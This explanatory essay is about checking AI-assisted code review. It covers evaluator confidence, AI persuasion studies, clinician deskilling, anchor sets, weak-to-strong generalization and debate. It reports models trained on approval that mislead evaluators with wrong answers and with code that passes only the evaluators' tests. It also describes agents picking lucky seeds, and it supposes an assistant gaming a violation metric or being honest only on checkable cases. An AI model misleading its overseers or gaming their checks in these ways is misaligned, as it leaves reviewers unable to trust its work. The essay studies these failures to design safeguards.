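Evaluators could state 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence that an output was correct. In the reading task, they marked more of the wrong answers as 100% after the model was trained. In the programming task, they mostly marked the wrong programs as 75%, probably because they knew the problems were hard. A 90% threshold would therefore have excluded many of the wrong programs they approved, but accepted many of the wrong reading answers. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as true probabilities, because the payment scheme for the programming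 task discouraged people from choosing 50%.

Training also removed some of the signs that people use to spot mistakes. Before training, the model sometimes started an argument for one option and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its programs were harder to read but often passed every test that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. A program from before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

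The evaluators had no AI assistant, so these mistakes would count as unassisted judgments. If an assistant also missed them, they would become shared errors. The programming result calls for some caution because the reward came from passing the two simplest official tests, as a stand-in for human approval, and not from a model of that approval. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, which supports their view that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

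### How persuasive current models are

The models in that experiment had only 7 billion parameters. More recent ones are better at changing people's minds than human experts are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders were:

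- 132 ordinary crowd workers;
- 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants;
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

The best-performing humans could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the crowd workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

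In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, instead of almost 300 words sent at once. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

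The questions were about policy, so these experiments don't show whether people became more accurate or better calibrated. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which a code-review assistant should not have. But training an assistant on reviewers' approval could teach it similar methods, and much of the persuasive effect seems to come from the amount of information. A company could test whether reviewers are less likely to accept false critiques when critiques are shorter, and how many real faults they then miss.

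### Combining people and AI by confidence

Confidence can also be used to decide who should judge. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked an AI fact-checker 50 times about each of 1,918 sentences. The AI's answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. These figures put the AI's accuracy on the remaining sentences at about 92%, so it was right more often when it was more confident. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from among those that performed best on these same sentences, so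 the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

Raters did even better when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its reasoning or verdict, which brought the overall figure to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and forms of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer began to do harm. A form of help that passes a test in its first month may therefore need to be tested again later.

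A follow-up on more varied tasks had less success. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. Combining its answers with people's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was too similar on right and wrong answers to identify those items. The researchers had already adjusted its stated confidence to match its accuracy, but as with Ben, this can't add information that the original confidence lacked.

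They also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Instead of picking a threshold such as 90% by feel, a company can set it using cases that people have already judged. *Trust or Escalate*, an anonymous submission to the 2025 ICLR conference, does this for AI judges that compare pairs of answers. The method, selective evaluation, lets a judge abstain when it isn't confident enough. Let f(x) be the judge's verdict, c(x) its confidence and λ the threshold. The aim is that

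Pr(f(x) = human verdict | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people. The method finds λ as follows:

1. Collect a random sample of cases with human verdicts, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
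4. If the limit is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α is 10% and the upper limit should hold with 90% probability. At one threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 cases. The upper limit is just under 8%, so this threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge disagrees on 34 of 400, or 8.5%, but the upper limit is above 10%, so the search stops.

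When the target was 90% agreement on which of two summaries was better, the method met it in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It did this by abstaining on 44% of cases and passing cases to stronger models when weaker ones were unsure. GPT-4 Turbo, which judged every case, never met the target. For 95% agreement, the judges had to abstain on 71% of cases.

How often a judge must abstain depends on how informative its confidence is. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo how confident it was in its comparisons of chatbot answers, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 55%. The AUROC rose to 72% when they had the model imitate several different annotators and used the average as its confidence.

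The guarantee covers only agreement with human verdicts, so a judge that repeats a mistake most people share will pass. It also assumes that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls and that new cases come from the same source as the sample. Training an assistant to raise reviewers' confidence would violate the second assumption, because later cases would no longer be comparable to the sample. Because the guarantee is an average over all accepted cases, it can hide repeated mistakes about one rare drug, just as a low violation rate can.

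A company could set thresholds for its reviewers in the same way, using code with faults it already knows, but it would need a separate threshold for each assistance level. For example, reviewers working alone might be right 95% of the time when they state 85% confidence, but with help they might reach that accuracy only when they state 98%. Those thresholds would make "confident" mean the same thing at both levels.

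### How help can get around the confidence filter

The agreement rule can miss harmful help in two ways. Both are inferences from the definition of the rule, not experimental results. The earlier example of 1,000 outputs shows how they work:

| | Confident with help | Unsure with help |
|---|---|---|
| Confident alone | 380 | 20 |
| Unsure alone | 420 | 180 |

The rule compares verdicts only on the 380 outputs in the top left, where it found 19 violations. Suppose help made reviewers sure of a wrong verdict on 84 of the 420 outputs in the bottom left. One in five of those 420 verdicts would be wrong, but the violation rate would still be 5%. When help makes a reviewer sure of a wrong verdict, the rule finds a violation only if she was sure of the opposite verdict when she worked alone. Recchia and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have little idea of the answer, so the rule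 would probably have missed most of the false confidence in their experiments.

The test of direction does use such doubtful items, but it can also miss this problem. Suppose reviewers rate 200 changes at 50%, and help then moves half to 95% and half to 5%. The average is still 50%, so the test detects no problem, even if only 60% of the new verdicts are right. To detect this overconfidence, the company needs cases with known answers that reviewers are unsure about without help, such as planted faults they tend to miss.

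Help can also lower the violation rate by making people unsure, which removes cases from the comparison. If developers penalise violations, an assistant might learn to do this by adding warnings. It can also happen by accident, and some of the doubts may be justified. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, arguments for both sides made people less ready to accept the model's answer, which probably helped them when the answer was wrong.

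This second problem is easier to fix. The company can ask reviewers for a verdict even when they are unsure, and compare the two verdicts on all 400 outputs they were confident about when working alone. A case then stays in the comparison even if extra warnings in the critiques make reviewers unsure, as long as months of using the assistant have not changed how confident reviewers are when working alone.

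## Whether unassisted judgment stays the same once people use AI

The agreement rule checks assisted verdicts against unaided ones, so it relies on reviewers' unaided judgment staying much the same after months of working with an assistant. If exposure to AI changes that judgment, assisted and unaided verdicts can shift together while the violation rate stays low.

### Two verdicts that move together

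Suppose that in January the pharmacy company has 380 jointly confident cases. In 38 of them, the code contains a copy of a dose limit instead of looking it up in the drug database. This is a fault because the copy will be wrong once the limit changes, and reviewers reject all 38 with and without help. In February the company updates the assistant, and the new version treats copied limits as harmless. Reviewers who read its critiques start to approve such code, and by July they also approve it when they work alone. The mix of cases and everything else stay the same.

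| Month | Unassisted verdicts wrong | Assisted verdicts wrong | Both wrong | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| February | 3% | 14% | 1% | 15% |
| July | 13% | 14% | 11% | 5% |

Between January and July, both kinds of verdict shift on the same 10% of cases. In the equation v = e₀ + eₖ − 2b, this changes v by 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 percentage points, because the whole increase is shared error. A company that measured the rate only in January and July would see no change. If it also measured in February, it would see the rate fall from 15% to 5% by July and might conclude that someone had fixed the assistant.

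The rate of disagreement between unaided and assisted verdicts rises if reviewers become worse at finding faults alone but stay confident, while their assisted verdicts remain as good as before. Anyone who treats the unaided verdict as the standard may then blame the assistant for the reviewers' loss of skill.

### People who pick up an AI's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people can absorb an AI's bias within a single session. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an AI on the answers of 50 people, who chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The AI amplified this bias, choosing "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

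Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time across these sets, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. This suggests that when reviewers write down a verdict before seeing a critique, that critique can't influence the verdict, but the critiques they saw earlier still can.

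A separate group saw other people's answers instead of the AI's, and their own first answers hardly changed. The answers they saw were less biased than the AI's, but participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. When people thought the AI was a person, their first answers reached only 55.3% in the last block.

Exposure to AI can also improve unaided judgment. In a second task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went from left to right, first alone and then with three programs. One program overstated the share by about 25 percentage points on average. While people worked with it, their own overestimates grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally large.

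Glickman and Sharot controlled the AI's answers and compared several versions, so they have good evidence that the AI caused the changes. But these were quick perceptual judgments about factual questions, and the researchers did not test whether the bias lasted. A reviewer who can spend half a day reading and running code has a better chance of noticing that her assistant is wrong.

### Advice on moral questions

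*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) examines judgments for which there is no agreed answer. The researchers gave each of 1,851 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, someone can flip a switch to send the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. Participants were randomly assigned to read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. All the advice came from ChatGPT, which had produced arguments for both sides when the researchers reworded the question. Half the conditions attributed the advice to a human-sounding "moral advisor" instead.

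People's judgments followed the advice in both versions. In the bridge version, most people approved of the sacrifice after reading advice for it and disapproved after reading advice against it. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made depended on which advice they got, in most comparisons by as much as their actual judgments did. This would not have happened if people could discount the advice's influence. A company therefore can't learn what a reviewer's unassisted verdict would have been by asking her what she would have thought without the critique.

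The experiment was randomized, but Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who correctly identified both the advice and its source. These people may have paid more attention to the advice than the rest. Every group received advice, so the results show how much people's judgments differed between the two kinds of advice, but not how far either kind moved them from the judgment they would have made without it. Participation took about five minutes, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

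In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, a follow-up with 1,925 people across two studies, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. But decisions based on negative emotions were more resistant, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Cheng and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, found that flattering AI replies can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI. This suggests why people may keep returning to an AI that is a bad influence on them.

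### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared records from four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI for colonoscopy. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

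The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the season, other trends or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The second group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so if the doctors did miss more adenomas, these were probably mainly the less serious ones.

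A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

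| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the 95% range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid little attention to it. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

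Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore fade once people stop using AI. Reviewers under the agreement rule would keep using AI between their unaided verdicts, so they are more like the Polish doctors.

Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period. The question matters most for people still in training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomized trials, names the effect on trainees' later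 unaided performance as the priority for research.

Software engineers may have a similar problem. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Anthropic in which 52 engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code. The assisted engineers had failed to learn something rather than lost a skill they already had, but a reviewer who knows a new program only through her assistant's summaries will also struggle to judge it alone. The article also mentions accountants who had relied on automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

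### Verdicts recorded before the AI arrives

The most direct remedy is an anchor set, a stored set of items with the verdicts people gave before they started using AI. In the example, the company would store its January verdicts and ask reviewers to judge the same code without AI in July. They would now approve the 38 changes with copied limits. If two unassisted reviews normally differ on 14 of 380 cases, as in an earlier example, about 50 changed verdicts would stand out, especially since most would involve the same fault.

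The anchor set shows that verdicts have changed, but not whether they have become worse. The reviewers may have learned something from a good assistant, as participants did from the accurate program in the experiment with moving dots. Someone has to examine the changed verdicts to find out, which is much easier if the company also stored the reviewers' reasons.

The main drawback is time. At two hours per item, 380 unaided verdicts take 760 hours, or about 19 working weeks for one person, and the company has to do this work before the assistant has saved it any time. If its reviewers already use AI, it is too late to collect these verdicts properly. The company could search its archives for old code reviews, but these probably won't include stated confidence. It must also keep the stored verdicts out of the assistant's training data, or the assistant may learn to handle only those items correctly.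 Reviewers will remember items they see often, so each test should use only part of the set.

### Control items in everyday work

A method that takes fewer resources is to slip a few repeated items into reviewers' ordinary work at regular intervals. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. An AI system had produced six of the ideas, and the seventh, which was the same in both rounds, came from a recent published paper. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

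Between the rounds, the team used the first ratings to improve how the system chose its ideas. The AI's ideas then showed no improvement once the team subtracted each person's change in rating for the unchanged idea. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI's ideas had gained 0.29 points and the unchanged idea had gained 0.44.

The title claims more than the data support. The 95% range for the gain of 0.44 is −0.12 to 1.01, so the gain could be due to chance. Every participant had seen AI-generated ideas, so even a real change might have come from something else, such as getting used to the rating form. The correction is also imprecise, with a 95% range of −0.77 to 0.45, which doesn't rule out that the AI's ideas really had improved by 0.29.

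The study is more convincing on how unreliable a single control item is. One person's rating of the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise. With that much variation, a study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44 points.

More control items per person would help, but Zhang and colleagues used only one to avoid tiring people, because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. A few control items can also miss drift that affects only one kind of work. If reviewers now judge 10% of items differently, there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen control items include none of those. With thirty, the chance is 4%, but reviewers are more likely to notice that some items are repeats.

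### Evaluators without AI, and time away from it

To show that AI caused a change, the company needs evaluators who don't use the assistant, preferably chosen at random, as well as anchor sets and control items. Suppose reviewers who use AI approve 60% of control items in January and 70% in July when working without it, while reviewers who don't use AI go from 60% to 64%. The company can then attribute about 6 of the 10 percentage points to AI, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A comparison group of doctors who didn't use AI could have shown Budzyń and colleagues how much of the fall in detection was seasonal.

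This remedy is expensive because the company pays some reviewers to work without a tool that would make them faster and perhaps better. The reviewers who agree to this may also differ from their colleagues, and they may gradually become less familiar with how everyone else works.

Keeping anyone unexposed is also difficult. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 100 people looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them White men, for 1.5 seconds at a time. When asked which of six real people in photographs was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose a White man 38% of the time, up from 32% before they saw the AI-generated pictures. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. Reviewers who never use the assistant may still read AI-written code all day and could get used to how it is typically written.

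Rotation, in which reviewers regularly spend time working without AI, is easier to organise. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while most late-career ones had stopped using the software. They suggest that early-career doctors should practise both with and without it. The idea is reasonable, but 13 interviews can't show that it works.

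The results from Poland are discouraging because the doctors there already alternated between working with and without AI. The software switched on and off automatically depending on the date, and unaided detection still fell. The Norwegian researchers suspect that the loss fades after people stop using AI. If so, longer breaks might work better, but their trial didn't test rotation. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

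Rotation can also harm the people who depend on the work. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps more often with the software than before they had it. If their detection rate falls again during breaks from the software, some patients will go home with polyps that the doctors would have found with it.

### Why a stored set goes out of date

An anchor set becomes less useful over time even if nobody's judgment drifts. If a tenth of the company's work is replaced each quarter by work of a new kind, a set that covered all of the work at the start covers only 43% of it after two years. The correct verdict on an item can also change. When a regulator lowers a dose limit, code that was safe may become dangerous, and a reviewer who repeats the stored verdict will then be wrong.

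People's considered aims can also change for good reasons. Suppose the company decides, after discussion, that readable code matters less now that models maintain most of it. The January set still contains rejections of unreadable code, and enforcing them would lock in a preference the company has deliberately given up. The company should keep the old verdicts and add a new, dated one that gives the reason for the change. A deliberate change will usually have such a record, while reviewers may drift without noticing.

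Separate ratings for readability, speed and safety would make it clearer what had changed. Zhang and colleagues collected such ratings and found no significant change in how much weight researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. However, the researchers' overall ratings of the same idea varied a lot.

Adding new items creates another problem, because the people who judge them may have been using AI for years. If each yearly update adds drift on another 3% of items, each will look much like the one before, but the total could reach 15% after five years. The company should keep testing people on the original items as long as the work still includes anything like them. For new kinds of work, evaluators should record their verdicts without AI before the company releases an assistant for that work. This is possible only for work that people can judge without AI, so even a well-maintained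 anchor set will leave out the hardest tasks.

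## Whether agreement on easier cases carries over to harder ones

Companies need AI help most on their hardest work, but anchor sets and the agreement rule leave that work out. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers were confident about 380 both with and without help, and about another 420 only with help. The company can measure a violation rate on the 380, but it mostly wants to know whether to trust the verdicts on the 420.

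The violation rate doesn't depend on how many of the 420 verdicts are wrong. Even if an expert review finds that 5% of the assisted verdicts on the 380 are wrong, the company can apply that figure to the 420 only if help works the same way on both groups, and it may not. A reviewer might check every critique of simple code but accept critiques of complicated code because she can't follow them. Complicated code may also have kinds of faults that simple code lacks, such as two distant files that each work alone but fail together. A helper that can tell which cases people can check could also be honest about those and dishonest about the rest.

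Some of the 380 are harder than others, so the company can at least look for a trend. Suppose it sorts them by how long reviewers took when working alone, and finds 2 of the 19 violations in the quickest third, 5 in the middle third and 12 in the slowest. The rate rises from under 2% to almost 10%, so the company shouldn't expect the overall rate of 5% to hold for the other 420. It should check which verdict was wrong in the 12 violations from the slowest third, though, because unaided reviewers also make more mistakes on harder code.

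### Chains of levels

Instead of one large jump from easy cases to hard ones, a company can take many small steps. Suppose it has six assistance levels, 0 to 5, and the verdicts at each level differ from those at the next on 2% of cases. If the verdicts at levels 0 and 5 differ on some item, at least one of the five steps must have changed the verdict. Writing v(i, j) for the violation rate between levels i and j, this gives

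v(0, 5) ≤ v(0, 1) + v(1, 2) + v(2, 3) + v(3, 4) + v(4, 5)

so five steps at 2% allow a difference of up to 10%. The difference reaches 10% if each step reverses verdicts on different items. With yes-or-no verdicts, a second reversal on the same item restores the original verdict, but this helps very little. If each step reversed verdicts at random, levels 0 and 5 would still differ on about 9.2% of items.

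The bound holds only if every rate is calculated on the same items, those on which all six levels are confident. In practice a company would probably calculate each rate on all the items on which two neighbouring levels are both confident. Suppose levels 4 and 5 are both confident on 700 items and differ on 14 of them, or 2%. If all six levels are confident on only 100 of the 700, all 14 differences could be among those 100, where the rate would be 14%. The sum of the measured rates would then not be a valid bound.

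As the work gets harder, people can judge fewer items without AI help. The table shows what the company could learn from 1,000 outputs of each kind, assuming that levels 0 and 5 actually differ on 10% of the items they share.

| Kind of work | Items shared by levels 0 and 5 | Expected violations | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current code | 380 | 38 | about 7% to 13% |
| Harder code | 100 | 10 | about 5% to 18% |
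| Code that few people can follow | 10 | 1 | under 1% to about 45% |

In the bottom row, there is a 35% chance of finding no violations at all. Neighbouring levels share far more items, but comparing only neighbours can miss a gradual drift. Suppose each new helper is slightly more lenient than the last and leads reviewers to approve another 2% of items. A company that tolerates a 3% difference between neighbours will accept every step, although by level 5 reviewers will approve an additional 10% of all items, which they would have rejected at level 0. Comparing each level with level 0 would show a difference of 2% at level 1 and 4% at level 2, which exceeds the limit.

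Comparisons with level 0 have the opposite weakness. If the leniency affects only code nobody can judge without AI assistance, these comparisons show no violations at any level, while comparisons between neighbouring levels still show 2% each time. The company should make both kinds of comparison and add some between levels two or three steps apart. For example, levels 2 and 5 would differ by 6% and share more items than levels 0 and 5.

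### Strong models with weak supervisors

Leike's validation schemes depend on a model that learns from verdicts people can give and then judges well where they can't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiments had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
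2. Fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best the student could be expected to reach.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 60.7% and the ceiling model 63.7%. The student therefore recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 58%, whereas it would have recovered none by copying the supervisor.

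Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% from supervisors nearly as large as themselves, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. Results were weakest for reward modeling, where students usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than 20%. This is discouraging for assisted evaluation, since reward modeling is the task most like judging AI work.

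Burns and colleagues also built a chain of models, in which each student then supervised a larger one. With two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, students recovered much more of the gap on chess puzzles. In preliminary experiments, the chain helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Small steps helped where a large step had caused the problem, so a company can't assume that adding levels of assistance will make the top level more reliable.

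### Students that copy mistakes

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably higher agreement, which means the students had learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, which surprised the researchers, because larger models should be better at copying.

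To discourage the student from copying its supervisor, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" changed the training objective. Part of the objective still rewarded matching the supervisor's labels, while the rest, up to 75% for the largest students, reinforced the student's own more confident answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

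In another experiment, the researchers made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by stating them in a sentence added to each question. The average PGR then fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to under 5% with the new method. By contrast, when the researchers flipped correct labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students, depending on how predictable the supervisors' mistakes are.

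Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so the human simulator may be a greater danger than their results suggest. They also acknowledge that the students had probably seen similar language tasks in their training text. The image experiment avoids the second problem because its students had never seen labelled images.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the gains, in which weak labels draw out a feature the strong model has already learned. If so, reviewers' labels on simple code could be enough to draw out a concept of safety that also covers complicated code. But this requires that the model already has such a concept, and that the labels draw out that concept rather than one of what reviewers believe.

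### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. On a set of chat preferences, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

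One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 93%, used a consistency check in training. The student compared two answers in both orders, and the method rewarded it for being confident and for preferring the same answer both times. The weak labels supplied some of the information that consistency alone can't provide.

The 97% result is weaker evidence about cases whose answers nobody knows. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time. Some used these scores to pick lucky random seeds, the starting values for training. A company would get no such scores for code that nobody can judge.

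The best method also worked on maths and coding tasks, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance.

### Training on easy cases

A weak supervisor labels every case but gets many wrong, whereas reviewers may be able to label easy cases correctly but not label hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues studied this second situation with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings are based on human players' results. They trained models on puzzles rated below a limit, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models without this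 training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Later studies have produced conflicting results. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well for hard questions as training on hard data, according to Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Kordi and colleagues suspect that such studies overestimated the effect because they divided questions into only two or three groups, usually by how hard people find them.

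Their own study rated questions by how hard they are for AI. They collected the answers of thousands of models to six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

They sorted each set into ten groups by β, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Models improved most on groups next to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and with large gaps some models did worse than before training. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest group did well on other easy questions, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half.

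The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and some groups contained fewer than 100 questions, so larger models with more data might do better. Still, the results suggest that a company should be more careful the more a hard case differs from those its reviewers have judged without AI help.

Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people find hard are often not the ones models find hard. In one set of maths problems, those with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another set there was almost no relationship (−0.08). This mismatch could help or harm a company that relies on agreement. The helper may easily judge a change that baffles reviewers, but it may also struggle with one that looks just like those it has always judged well. Sorting cases by how long reviewers take, as in the earlier example, would not show which ones are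 hard for the helper.

### Which experiments withheld the answers

To test whether success on easy cases carries over to hard ones, researchers must know the answers to the hard cases but keep those answers out of training. All of these experiments did this, but some used the answers for more than calculating a final score.

| Experiment | Labels for training | Use of the correct answers to the test cases |
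|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, weak supervisors | A small model's labels | Scoring, and many checks while developing the methods |
| Burns and colleagues, chess puzzles by difficulty | Correct moves on easy puzzles | Scoring |
| Kordi and colleagues | Correct answers in one difficulty group | Scoring, and sorting questions by difficulty |
| Canavan and colleagues, probe trained on easy examples | Correct answers to comparisons of numbers | Scoring, and choosing which layer of the model to read |
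| Wen and colleagues | A small model's labels | A score after every attempt, without limit |

The extra uses matter because a company can't copy them. Burns and colleagues limited the problem by developing their methods without GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Canavan and colleagues tested the largest jump, from comparing numbers to spotting malicious computer commands, and their results depended heavily on the model.

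These experiments show whether a model trained on easy or flawed labels answers hard questions well. They don't directly test what a company using the agreement rule wants to know, which is whether a low violation rate on jointly confident cases predicts accurate verdicts on the rest. Researchers could test this by adapting sandwiching. They would give reviewers ten different helpers, measure each helper's violation rate on the cases people can judge alone, and use it to predict how often reviewers will be wrong on the hard cases. Experts would reveal the answers only after these predictions were made. If the helpers with the lowest violation rates did no better than the others on the hard cases, the rule would have little value there.

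### Debate and interactive proofs

In theory, a limited judge can check work far beyond their ability if each claim depends on smaller ones in a known way. Interactive proofs in complexity theory use this idea by having a weak verifier question a powerful prover. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

Suppose a pharmacy program has added up eight doses of 5, 6, 4, 6, 3, 8, 2 and 6 mg. The true total is 40 mg, but debater A claims it is 41. The debate with B goes like this:

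1. A has to split the claim, and says that the first four doses make 22 and the last four make 19. The judge confirms that 22 + 19 = 41.
2. B disputes the 22. A says that the first two doses make 12 and the next two make 10, and the judge confirms that 12 + 10 = 22.
3. B disputes the 12. A says that the first dose is 5 and the second is 7, which do add up to 12.
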